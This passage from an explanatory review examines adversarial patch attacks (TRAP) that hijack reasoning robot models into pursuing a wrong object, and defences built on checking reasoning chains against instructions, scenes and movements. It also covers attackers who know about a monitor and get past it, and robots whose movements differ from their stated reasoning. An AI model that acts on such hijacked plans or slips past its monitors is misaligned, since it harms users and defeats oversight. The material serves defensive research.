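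The TRAP results suggest that the target used to search for training patches could matter a lot. GraspVLA was vulnerable to patches aimed at its reasoning chain but not to those aimed only at its movements. A defender who trained it only on patches aimed at its movements might therefore leave it open to attacks on its reasoning.

Supplying correct chains also means that the movement decoder never trains on a wrong one. In every training example, the box is on the object that the instruction names, so the decoder can do perfectly well in training by moving toward the box and ignoring the instruction. That may be part of why GraspVLA ignored the instruction when Huang and colleagues swapped it.

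### Adding the chain to the loss

A defender could try to close both gaps. The loss below is only a sketch, and nobody appears to have trained a robot with it. C(R | O, I) is the error in the chain, and A(a | R, O, I) is the error in the movement when the model has chain R:

C(R | O, I) + A(a | R, O, I)

+ λ₁ × [ C(R | O′, I) + A(a | R, O′, I) ]

+ λ₂ × A(a | R̃, O′, I)

The top line is ordinary training. In the λ₁ terms, the model receives a patched picture and must produce the correct chain and the correct movement. The λ₂ term supplies a mismatched chain, R̃, from another task in the same scene, but still requires the movement the user asked for. In the carrot example, the picture is patched and the box is on the knife, but the model is still trained to move towards the carrot.

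The inner search should probably imitate TRAP by picking another object on the table and looking for the patch that makes the model most likely to write the chain for that object. A search for any error might mostly find patches that put the box on bare tablecloth, and the robot would learn to resist failures of little use to the attacker.

This would take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues made a separate patch for each task, and a trainer would have to keep making new ones as the model changed. The chain terms also assume that the chain is made of tokens, so models that reason in hidden vectors would need something else.

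The main risk comes from the λ₂ term. The model writes its chain from the same picture and instruction that the decoder already has, so the decoder could in principle work out everything in the chain itself. The chain is useful because it saves the decoder that work. If a large share of the chains in training are wrong, the easiest solution for the decoder to learn may be to ignore all of them.

The robot could then lose the benefit of its reasoning chain. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GraspVLA without its chain missed even familiar kinds of object one time in three. Most owners would not accept that failure rate to protect against an attack they may never face.

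The loss might be smaller than this. Deng and colleagues compared models built with and without the chain, so their figures can't separate two possible benefits. The chain may help because the decoder reads it while the robot works, or because learning to write it gives the model a better grasp of the scene. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier paper, ECoT-lite, which suggests that most of the benefit in its setting comes from learning to write the chain. If so, a robot could ignore its chain and stay nearly as capable. This may not hold for GraspVLA, whose action expert appears to depend heavily on the box and grasp pose.

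Ideally, the decoder would compare the chain with the instruction and follow the chain only when the two agree. Keeping the share of wrong chains low during training might encourage this, since the chain would usually still be worth following. The comparison would work better for a box on the wrong object than for a box a few centimetres off, because the instruction doesn't specify positions that precisely.

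Teaching a robot to override its chain would also make the chain an unreliable guide to what the robot is about to do. A person or program that approved a chain about the carrot would learn little about the movement. Correcting the chain would stop working too, because the repair that Trinh and colleagues tested on DeepThinkVLA depends on the model following the chain it is given. A builder who plans to check the chain while the robot works should keep λ₂ small or leave its term out.

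## Checking the reasoning against the instruction, the scene and the action

A program can rarely detect a wrong reasoning chain by examining the chain alone. For example, "Pick up the knife" is a good plan if the user asked for the knife. The program has to compare the chain with the user's instruction, the scene in front of the camera or the movement the robot is about to make.

These comparisons catch different attacks. Suppose again that the user asks for the carrot and a knife lies next to it. If every check worked perfectly, the results would be:

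| Effect of the attack | Chain and instruction | Chain and scene | Chain and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is to get the knife, and the arm goes to the knife | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| The plan is to get the knife, but the arm keeps repeating one movement | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| The box is on bare tablecloth, and the arm goes there | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| The plan is to get the carrot, but the arm goes to the knife | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

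A successful TRAP attack has the effect shown in the top row, so only comparing the reasoning chain with the instruction would catch it. That comparison misses the attack in the bottom row, where a patch changes the robot's movements but not its reasoning chain.

### Comparing the chain with the instruction

Huang and colleagues built a detector that runs separately from the robot's model and compares the model's chain of reasoning with the instruction. The detector has three versions because reasoning VLAs write their chains in different forms.

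GraspVLA's chain contains the coordinates of a box, which can't be compared directly with the word "carrot". The detector therefore uses an open-vocabulary object detector, a network that draws a box around a named object, and checks whether GraspVLA's box matches the one this network draws around the carrot. A common measure of a match is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Huang and colleagues don't give their measure or the threshold for rejecting a box.

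For MolmoAct, the same kind of network finds the carrot, and the detector checks whether the predicted path is consistent with the carrot's box.

For InstructVLA, the check uses a small text encoder to turn the instruction and the written subtask into vectors, then measures how similar their meanings are. This version doesn't use the camera image, so a patch can influence it only by changing what InstructVLA writes. The box and path versions depend on an image that contains the patch.

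The team also gave the job to GPT-5, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI. They report its results as differences from their own detector's, so the GPT-5 figures below come from subtraction:

| Form of chain | Clean cases accepted | Same, GPT-5 | Attacks rejected | Same, GPT-5 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (GraspVLA) | 87.00% | 75.00% | 92.50% | 93.80% | 201.67 ms |
| Path (MolmoAct) | 77.01% | 82.80% | 87.42% | 79.40% | 114.35 ms |
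| Subtask (InstructVLA) | 86.07% | 95.50% | 91.94% | 100.00% | 2.62 ms |

These are the only published results for a defence tested on TRAP, and the detector catches most of the attacks. GPT-5 was clearly better at judging text, but it rejected a quarter of the clean boxes, perhaps because language models are not very good with coordinates. It is also much slower and more expensive. The delay might be acceptable for InstructVLA, which needs a check only when the text changes.

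Huang and colleagues describe the extra time as small compared with the robot's own computation. This is true of the text check, which adds about 0.2% to InstructVLA's 1.3 seconds, but harder to accept for the box check. Deng and colleagues reported about 200 milliseconds per pass for GraspVLA, so waiting for the box check each time would roughly halve the robot's speed, allowing for differences in hardware. Running the check alongside the robot would avoid the wait, but the arm could then start moving before an alarm arrived.

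The clean cases that the detector rejects are a bigger problem. MolmoAct completed only about half of its tasks in clean conditions, so some of its unattacked paths probably miss the object, and an alarm about such a path is useful even though it counts as a false alarm here. In other cases the object detector may fail to find the carrot. The text check could also work poorly on the indirect requests that InstructVLA was built for. If somebody asks for something to clean the table with, "Pick up the sponge" is the right subtask, but it has few words in common with the request.

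A low similarity threshold would let such subtasks through, but it might also let through "pick up the orange" when the user said "pick up the apple", since the two differ by one word. Any threshold involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Huang and colleagues report one point on that trade-off for each version and don't say how many cases it is based on.

They also did not report a test against an attacker who knew about the detector. This is a serious gap because, in the experiments in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, a different score comparing the plan with the instruction fell to chance or below once the attacker adapted to it.

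Rejecting a plan also doesn't complete the user's task. The box version is the most promising here because the object detector has already found the carrot. A defender could try replacing GraspVLA's box with the detector's, and GraspVLA would probably follow it, but the results cover only accepting and rejecting plans.

### How many alarms would be real

A check that rejects 92.50% of attacks and accepts 87.00% of clean cases sounds quite accurate. Whether it is useful depends on how often attacks happen. If q is the share of tasks that an attacker targets, d is the share of attacks the check catches and f is its false alarm rate, then

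share of alarms that are real = q × d / [ q × d + (1 − q) × f ]

Suppose an attacker targets 1 task in 1,000 and the robot runs the box check once per task. In a million tasks, the check catches 925 of the 1,000 attacks. It also raises false alarms on 13% of the 999,000 clean tasks, or 129,870 times. Only 925 of the 130,795 alarms, about 0.7%, are real. An operator who investigated every alarm would go through about 140 false ones for each real one, and would probably stop investigating long before finding an attack.

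For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to about 0.09% with no loss in detection.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. The check misses 75 attacks and raises no alarm in 869,130 clean tasks, so a task without an alarm has about a 1 in 11,600 chance of having been under attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. An alarm is also more likely to be real where attacks are common; if an attacker targeted one task in ten, about 44% of alarms would be real.

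The other difficulty is repetition. GraspVLA writes a new chain on every pass, and 20 passes take about four seconds. If the box check had a 13% chance of a false alarm on each pass, and the passes were independent, the chance of a clean run with no alarm would be 0.87 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 6%. The other 94% of clean runs would set off at least one alarm. The same calculations for the other checks give:

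| Check | False alarm rate | Real alarms, if 1 task in 1,000 is an attack | Clean runs with an alarm, after 20 independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 13.00% | 0.7% | 94% |
| Path | 22.99% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Subtask | 13.93% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Subtask, GPT-5 | 4.50% | 2.2% | 60% |

One remedy is to stop the robot only after several rejections. If the passes were independent, requiring 10 rejections out of 20 would stop only about 1 clean run in 14,000 and still catch nearly every attack that persisted. More than nine alarms in ten would then be real, even if only 1 task in 1,000 were attacked.

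But successive pictures of the same table look alike. If the object detector can't recognise a particular carrot in one picture, it will probably fail on the next one too. In the extreme case, 13% of clean runs would fail all 20 checks and the rest would pass them all, so counting rejections wouldn't help. A real robot would fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent errors. We can't tell where from the published rates, because Huang and colleagues don't say whether a "case" is a single chain or a whole run. Anyone who wants to use the detector needs to measure how its mistakes cluster within a run.

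Waiting for 10 rejections also takes at least two seconds at GraspVLA's normal speed, and the arm may have reached the knife by then.

### Comparing the chain with the scene

A reasoning chain can fit the instruction and still misdescribe the scene. For example, DeepThinkVLA sometimes writes that it has grasped the cream cheese when its gripper is empty. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST, a monitor for such mistakes.

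TRUST is a separate vision-language model that reads the reasoning chain as the robot's model writes it. After each word or word fragment, it estimates the probability that the finished chain will be correct. To train it, the team collected nearly 50,000 chains from a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, and a similar number from DeepThinkVLA. A third model labelled each chain as correct if the picture supported its claims and the behaviour it proposed was appropriate. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, judged the test chains, so "correct" here mostly means that another AI system judged the chain correct.

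On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST flagged 86.4% of the incorrect chains and 10.3% of the correct ones. Those rates aren't much better than the TRAP detector's, but nearly three quarters of TRUST's alarms were correct because the driving model's reasoning was already wrong in 24.1% of cases. A monitor that works well enough for frequent mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms when it has to find rare attacks.

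TRUST can also correct the chain while the model writes it. When the estimated probability of a correct chain falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp[ β × (g − average g) ]

Here g is TRUST's score for the chain with that token added, on a log-odds scale, and β sets how strongly TRUST intervenes. With β = 10, the value the team used for DeepThinkVLA, a token that scores 0.2 above the average becomes about seven times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

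This raised the share of correct chains in the driving model from 75.9% to 90.0%. It also cut the collision rate by 30.4% on 300 difficult simulated clips where the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route.

With the robot arm, by contrast, task success hardly changed, even though correct claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2% and correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. In the cream cheese example, correcting the false claim made little difference to the movements that followed.

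This seems to conflict with the finding by Trinh and colleagues that DeepThinkVLA did worse when they changed the objects named in its chain. They also cite an earlier experiment on another model, in which having a person correct the chain once per run raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The results may be compatible if the movements depend much more on the object named in the chain than on its statements about the gripper. If so, repairing a chain after a reasoning attack might help more than TRUST's results on the arm suggest, because the attack changes the named object. But the model versions and test suites also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

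TRUST's experiments dealt with ordinary mistakes. A hijacked plan can describe the scene accurately, since there is a knife on the table. TRUST might still flag the plan as inappropriate if it had the user's instruction. But each version of TRUST comes from the same family of vision-language models as the robot model it monitors, so a patch made for one might partly work on the other.

Correction also takes time. Each decision took about 4.4 seconds with DeepThinkVLA, and the robot then carried out only ten short movements before the next decision.

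### Choosing movements that match the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the chain of reasoning with the action. (They are not the team behind *Beyond Patch Removal*.) They trained a version of π0 to write a plan, along with the steps already done and the next step. On familiar tasks, they found that the written plans were reliable and that most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might write "pick up the soup" and then grasp the cream cheese.

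Their method, SEAL, takes advantage of the randomness in π0's movements. Once the model has written its next step, SEAL does the following:

1. It samples ten different sequences of movements from the model, each long enough to finish the step.
2. It runs each sequence in a simulator to predict the result.
3. It gives GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, the written step, a picture of the scene at the start of the task and pictures of the predicted result. GPT-4o judges whether the result achieves the step.
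4. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

The table shows average task success for models trained on the largest of the team's three datasets, with 50 trials per task:

| Test | π0 with no plan | π0 with a plan | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar long tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
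| Different surrounding objects | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned steps | 16% | 38% | 53% |

SEAL produces large gains without retraining the model, but it depends on the model sampling at least one good sequence. With the smallest training dataset, SEAL scored 16% on new combinations of steps, slightly below the 18% the model scored without it.

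All of these results come from simulation. SEAL predicted the result of each sequence with a copy of the simulator that ran the test, so its predictions were essentially perfect. After GPT-4o approved a sequence, the experiment continued from the state that the sequence had reached in the copy. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, and predictions from either would contain errors. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, or what had happened when one object hid another.

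The average time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one sampled sequence to 347 with ten. Each GPT-4o query took much longer than these averages suggest, running for 7 to 10 seconds in the background.

SEAL is a good defence against clumsiness, but it could make a reasoning attack worse, because GPT-4o receives the plan and the pictures but not the user's instruction. Suppose a patch makes the model write "pick up the knife". If every part of SEAL worked as intended, GPT-4o would reject any of the ten sampled sequences that missed the knife or knocked it aside. It would approve one that grasped the knife properly, and the robot would carry it out.

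In the physical TRAP tests, the robot often failed to deliver the knife even after the patch had changed its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues partly blame the random starting noise in GraspVLA's movements. SEAL removes that sort of failure, so if the plan has been hijacked, it might make some failed attacks succeed. It couldn't do this for all of them, since in some trials the box was on the patch instead of the knife. None of SEAL's tests involved an attack, so this is an inference from how the method works.

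SEAL should do better against a patch that redirects the arm without changing the plan. The plan would still be about the carrot, so GPT-4o should reject any sequence that ended with a knife in the gripper. But the same model generates all ten sequences from the same patched picture, so there may be no good one to choose.

An obvious improvement is to give GPT-4o the user's instruction as well as the plan, so that it can check whether the predicted result serves the request. This would cover both routes from the patch to the movements. That judgement is harder than the one SEAL makes now, because many correct steps don't resemble the instruction. For example, a robot asked to put the bowl in the drawer may need to open the drawer first.

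### How faithful the reasoning is

Checking a reasoning chain protects the robot only to the extent that the chain determines what the robot does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, for example if most of the benefit comes from learning to write it.

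In their strictest definition, the picture affects the action only through the chain. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as "turn right" (z₃) before it outputs a trajectory. A perfectly faithful version would follow

P(z₁ | O) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

The picture O appears only in the first term, so if somebody replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right whatever the picture showed. In the reasoning VLAs that Huang and colleagues attacked, the last step also uses the picture, because the robot can't locate a carrot from the word alone.

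Testing faithfulness properly means changing the chain and observing the action, which is hard to do during training. Foutter and colleagues instead check whether five pairs of items agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, judged the pairs, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the shares of consistent cases were:

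| Pair | Trained to imitate | Then trained for accurate trajectories | Then trained for both accuracy and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
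| All five pairs | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The models are very good at keeping one sentence of their reasoning consistent with the next, but much worse at describing the scene accurately or driving in line with that reasoning. In one example, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

These figures suggest that a defender would see many false alarms. Even with no attacker, a perfect monitor that compared the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory would flag 39.9% of cases from the model trained only to imitate. Training for consistency reduces that to 17.5%, but trajectory error is about 4% higher than with training for accuracy alone. These are driving models, and the rates for robot arms may differ, but it would be optimistic to assume that an arm's reasoning and movements normally agree.

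The benefits in unusual situations are less certain. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five successes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a chain is faithful, because a model could write a fully consistent explanation while computing the action by another route, as Foutter and colleagues point out. The swap experiment is stronger evidence because it measured what the robot did when the chain and the instruction conflicted. GraspVLA depends on its chain, which makes it easy to hijack but also makes its chain the most useful one to check. On MolmoAct and InstructVLA, a correct chain is much weaker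 evidence that the robot will do what the user asked.

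## What consistency checks miss, and attackers who know about them

Huang and colleagues' detector rejected about nine in ten TRAP attacks, but they don't report designing any patches to get past it. A real attacker might read about the detector and plan for it, and research on image classifiers suggests that this can make an attack far more likely to succeed.

### Why a test needs an informed attacker

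*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard that later robot studies borrow. It starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, a security rule from 1883 that defenders should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh on every run, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by probing the system. The existence of a monitor doesn't qualify, because a defender can't replace that secret once it leaks.

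By this standard, testing a defence only against older attacks is, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "of very limited utility". They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker may go straight to the case that fails.

The advice caught on. In 2017 almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack, and by 2020 nearly all did. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they tested, although almost all of these had passed such a test. The original teams had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

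The researchers did not always reduce accuracy to zero, and they acknowledge that some of the ideas might still help in another form. But some of the thirteen defences had many parts, and defeating one or two of those parts was often enough to defeat the whole defence, so adding more checks may not protect a robot.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers evaded all ten detection methods in one early study. It also concludes that no current defence for models that handle both images and text is simultaneously scalable, provable and robust in practice.

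Few of the defences for VLA models meet Carlini and colleagues' standard. CertVLA's theorem meets it for patches within a size limit, because the theorem holds no matter what the attacker knows.

### A check that failed once the attacker knew about it

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, dated July 2026, Trinh and colleagues put a consistency check through this kind of test. The check gives each reasoning chain that DeepThinkVLA writes a score:

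s = 0.5 × object + 0.2 × direction + 0.15 × gripper + 0.15 × form

The object part checks whether the chain mentions the instruction's object, using a list of 29 object names. The direction part looks at words such as "left" and "up", and the gripper part at words such as "grasp" and "release". The form part checks whether the text is a proper sentence of reasonable length. A low score is suspicious. If the user asks for the carrot and the chain is a fluent plan to get the knife, the object part falls to 0, which lowers an otherwise perfect score from 1 to 0.5.

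Trinh and colleagues edited the chains directly and left the picture alone. Every version of the edit replaced the object with another one. The versions differed in which parts of the check the attacker took into account:

| Parts the attacker allowed for | AUC, object part | AUC, direction part | AUC, whole check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
| Direction | 1.000 | 0.223 | 0.991 |
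| Object | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Both | 0.492 | 0.223 | 0.259 |

The check was almost perfect against an attacker who knew nothing about it, but no better than guessing against one who knew about the object part. Although the other three parts carry half the weight in the score, each had an AUC of 0.5 against the simple swap, so they contributed nothing. The check therefore relied on the object part alone, which is the kind of weakness that Tramèr and colleagues exploited.

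An AUC of 0.259 is worse than guessing, because the corrupted chains usually looked more consistent than the uncorrupted ones. A defender could instead flag chains that look too consistent, which would give an AUC of 0.741 against this attacker. But this reversed check would miss nearly all the simple swaps, and the attacker could adapt again.

The same thing happened when the robot ran in simulation. The check flagged 98.9% of simple swaps but only 5.5% of swaps designed with the check's object part in mind, slightly below its 6.3% false alarm rate on clean runs. Both kinds of swap lowered task success by about 8 percentage points.

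Eight points isn't much damage. The robot still did what the user asked in most runs, and Trinh and colleagues didn't report whether it ever carried out the attacker's task instead. This attacker could also rewrite the chain at will, whereas an attacker with a patch has to get the model to write the corrupted chain. The experiment therefore shows that a corrupted chain can pass a keyword check, but not that somebody with a printed patch could hijack a robot without setting off the check.

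Trinh and colleagues don't propose the check as a defence, and they note that other checks, such as one that compares meanings, might do better. Huang and colleagues' text check for InstructVLA does compare meanings, but they don't report testing it against an attacker who knows about it.

### When both answers come from the same picture

Most attacks on the image got past the check, even though they weren't designed to evade it. Trinh and colleagues slightly altered pixels across the whole image at five strengths, and the check's AUC never exceeded 0.692. When set to flag 10% of clean runs, the check caught between 19% and 38% of attacked ones. At the highest strength, DeepThinkVLA completed only 25.8% of its tasks, and the check still missed most of the attacked runs.

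The vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the model computes both its reasoning chain and its movements from them. If an attack corrupts the vectors, the chain and the movements can both be wrong and still agree, so a check that compares them can miss the attack.

This is why comparing GraspVLA's box with its movement would miss a TRAP attack. A monitor needs to compare against something the patch hasn't affected, such as the user's instruction.

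Trinh and colleagues also offer a formal limit on how much the average consistency score can differ between clean and attacked runs. Clean runs averaged 0.867 and the highest possible score is 1, so they put the limit at 0.133. This only limits how far the score can rise, and their argument doesn't rule out a fall of as much as 0.867. They describe the limit as descriptive, and their measurements are better evidence, since the average score never shifted by more than 0.022 under any of these image disturbances.

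Shared inputs probably aren't the whole explanation, either. Half of the score depends on whether the chain names the instruction's object, and the attacks never changed the instruction. If they had made the model write "knife" for "carrot", that half should have caught it, as it caught the simple swaps. More likely, the model kept naming the right object while the arm moved wrongly, since these attacks targeted the movements and weren't aimed at any particular object.

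The wording of the chain did change, but the change wouldn't help a monitor much. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the difference from the clean chain rose only from 0.37 under the weakest attack to 0.43 under the strongest, while task success fell from 86.2% to 25.8%. A monitor on a working robot also wouldn't have the clean chain for comparison.

### Adding a check on the movements

If the text looks normal while the arm misbehaves, the obvious remedy is to watch the arm too. Trinh and colleagues combined the two signals into one suspicion score for each step:

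suspicion = α × (1 − consistency) + (1 − α) × unusualness

Unusualness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a movement is from those the robot makes in clean runs of the same task. The monitor uses only the text when α is 1 and only the movements when α is 0. Each value of α has its own threshold, meant to flag 8% of clean runs.

They then applied the monitor to recordings of 600 runs under a stronger image attack, in which undefended DeepThinkVLA completed 49.8% of its tasks. The last two columns below follow from their published figures by arithmetic:

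| α | Clean runs flagged | Attacked runs flagged | Task success with monitor | Share of failing runs flagged | Share of successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | 55% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 42.8% | 33% | 14% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% | 6% | 2% |

The paper's main conclusion is that no weighting raised task success above the undefended 49.8%. No weighting could have, because the paper counts every flagged run as a failure, even if the robot completed the task. An alarm can therefore lower the success rate but never raise it. The paper says this, but it is easy to miss when reading only the headline result.

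Under the rule, a perfect attack detector would have a task success of 0%, because all 600 runs were under attack and it would flag every one. A monitor that never flagged anything would get 49.8%, the highest possible score. The text check ranks first in the table largely because it rarely flags anything. It flagged 4.2% of attacked runs and 3.7% of clean ones, so it could barely distinguish between them.

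A more sensible measure is which runs the monitor would have stopped. With the two signals weighted equally, it flagged 40% of the runs that were going to fail and 15% of those that were going to succeed. The movement check alone also flagged 15% of the successful runs, but only 24% of the failing ones. By this measure, combining the signals may well have helped.

It is hard to say how much equal weighting helped, because it also flagged more clean runs. Trinh and colleagues also don't report whether the alarms would have come early enough to stop the robot before a failure such as dropping the bowl.

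### Equal false alarm rates

Without the calibration, the combined monitor's advantage over the text check is inflated. When Trinh and colleagues gave the text check a fixed threshold of 0.7, the combined monitor with equal weights beat it by 24.6 percentage points of task success. But at that threshold, the text check rejected between 40% and 67% of clean runs, five to eight times the 8% target. They attribute the whole gain to this high rejection rate, and leave the gain out of their main results.

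In an earlier test on edited text, a threshold of 0.7 caught every simple swap and raised no false alarms. But that test averaged the score over a whole run, while the monitor checks it at every step, so one odd sentence was probably enough to trigger an alarm.

Comparing monitors that raise alarms at different rates can easily mislead. Suppose a robot completes half its tasks under attack, and flagged runs count as failures. Two monitors raise alarms at random, so neither can detect anything. One flags half of all runs, which lowers task success to 25%. The other flags 8%, which lowers it to 46%. The second monitor seems 21 points better only because it raises fewer alarms.

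The calibrated comparison has a milder form of the same problem. The thresholds were all set for a false alarm rate of 8%, but the actual rates ranged from 3.5% to 9.5%. Task success was 6.6 points lower with equal weighting than with the text check alone, at least partly because the text check raised fewer alarms.

Huang and colleagues didn't compare their detector with GPT-5 at equal false alarm rates either. For boxes and paths, one system accepted more clean cases and the other rejected more attacks, so we can't tell from the published figures which detector is better. Reporting how many attacks each one catches at the same false alarm rate, such as 5%, would settle this.

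Trinh and colleagues also tested an image attacker who knew about the movement check. The combined monitor's AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.669 on tasks that vary the objects and from 0.903 to 0.790 on tasks that vary the layout. This attacker ignored the text check, so one who prepared for both checks might do better.

Task success with the monitor also fell, from 59.3% to 46.0% on the object tasks. This drop is weak evidence about the monitor, because the new attack did more damage overall, and success without the monitor fell further, from 68.0% to 50.7%. The AUC is better evidence, though even a high AUC can make a monitor look more effective than it is. Before the attacker adapted, the monitor had an AUC of 0.895 on the object tasks but flagged only 14.0% of the attacked runs.

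### Why TRAP's detector did better

The two studies tested different things, so they don't necessarily disagree, even though one found a consistency check that caught most attacks and the other found one that missed most of them.

An attacker who wants the robot to go to the knife has to change its plan. For GraspVLA, that means moving the bounding box, a large change that an independent detector can notice. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can leave the plan alone and make the gripper close a few centimetres to one side of the carrot. The image attacks in the July study were of this second type, so the check had little to detect. They also spread small changes over the whole picture, and Trinh and colleagues say such attacks don't realistically model a printed patch.

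TRAP's detector is more fairly compared with the July check's result on simple swaps. In both cases the object had changed, the attacker wasn't trying to hide the change, and the check did well. The July study also tested attackers who did try to hide it. Until someone runs a similar test on TRAP's detector, its rejection rates are best read as an upper limit.

A fair test would limit the attacker to a printed pattern, because Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack stay within the limits the defence was built for. It would also measure how often the robot completes the attacker's task without setting off an alarm. For GraspVLA, a rough estimate of this rate is 6%, which an attacker who knows about the check would try to raise. The estimate multiplies the patch's 75.84% success rate by the 7.5% of attacks that the check missed, and it assumes that missed attacks succeed as often as the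 others.

The box version may well hold up better than a keyword check on DeepThinkVLA, which is close to a worst case for monitoring reasoning. Trinh and colleagues found that the model completed 92.7% of its tasks with an empty reasoning chain and 93.0% with a full one. A correct chain therefore guarantees very little about what the arm will do, although a wrong one can still lead to wrong actions.

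GraspVLA is close to the opposite case, because it follows its chain even when the chain contradicts the instruction. If its box really is on the carrot, the arm will probably go there, so an attacker would have to fool the object detector that the check relies on.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh and colleagues cite a similar argument about language models by Emmons and colleagues. If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can read the reasoning it needs, but if it can do the task without writing anything, the text may leave out whatever matters. The paper also cites a result in which monitors of written reasoning did well on average but very badly on the inputs where no other defence remained.

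*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's action can change while its written rationale stays the same, so a monitor has to check the action as well as the text.

The chain is still useful to a defender. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* points out that the usual safeguards on text, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to confirm them, never check the chain. In a TRAP attack the instruction is harmless, so those safeguards don't detect the attack.

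### Whether one patch could mislead both networks

The box and path checks also have a shared-input problem, because the object detector receives the same patched image as the robot. To get the knife past the box check, a patch would have to make GraspVLA put its box on the knife and make the detector identify the knife as the carrot. It would have to keep causing both errors, in two different networks, as the arm moved.

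A patch made for GraspVLA alone probably wouldn't do this. TRAP's success rate fell by more than half when Huang and colleagues moved patches between close variants of the same model, and an object detector differs from GraspVLA much more than those variants differ from each other. In the physical tests, GraspVLA sometimes drew its box around the patch itself, perhaps because the pattern had come to look like the knife. A detector searching for a carrot probably wouldn't choose a knife-like pattern, so the check should reject those boxes.

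But under Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender can't assume that the attacker targeted only GraspVLA. If the detector's weights are public, the attacker can study both networks. A single patch would then have to fool both, which may be too difficult with a small square but feasible with a tablecloth. Nothing in principle rules out such an attack, but none of these studies tried it.

The attacker could also aim only to make the detector miss the carrot. This is an untargeted attack, and those tend to be easier and to transfer better. If the builder set the robot to carry on when the detector finds nothing, the attack disables the check, but if the builder set it to stop, the attack only disables the robot. Stopping is clearly safer when there is a knife on the table, but the robot will also stop whenever the detector misses a carrot without being attacked.

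A builder can make attacks harder by giving the detector a different view from the robot's cameras. A pattern prepared for those cameras may not work from another angle, and in the physical tests the attack weakened when arm movements changed the scene too much. The builder could also use a detector that the attacker can't study closely, such as GPT-5, whose weights are not public. However, GPT-5 is slow and rejected a quarter of the clean boxes.

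Another option is to keep several detectors and pick one at random for each run. The choice would meet Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a secret, because it is new each time and the attacker can't learn it in advance. A patch would then have to work on most of the detectors to be reliable. Relying on this without a proper test would be unwise, though, because the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated included one built from several networks.

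## Monitoring internal signals and movements, and responding to an alarm

A monitor can use the vectors inside the robot's model or the movements it outputs instead of the reasoning chain. Every VLA model has both, even if nobody can read its reasoning. Researchers have mostly built these monitors to catch ordinary failures such as a dropped pot, and a robot that smoothly picks up the wrong object may not resemble any of those failures.

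### Detectors that learn from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that uses the vectors in the last layer of a VLA model, just before the model converts them into movements. When π0-FAST was failing at long simulated tasks, these vectors collected in the same region regardless of the task. In one run, they stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot.

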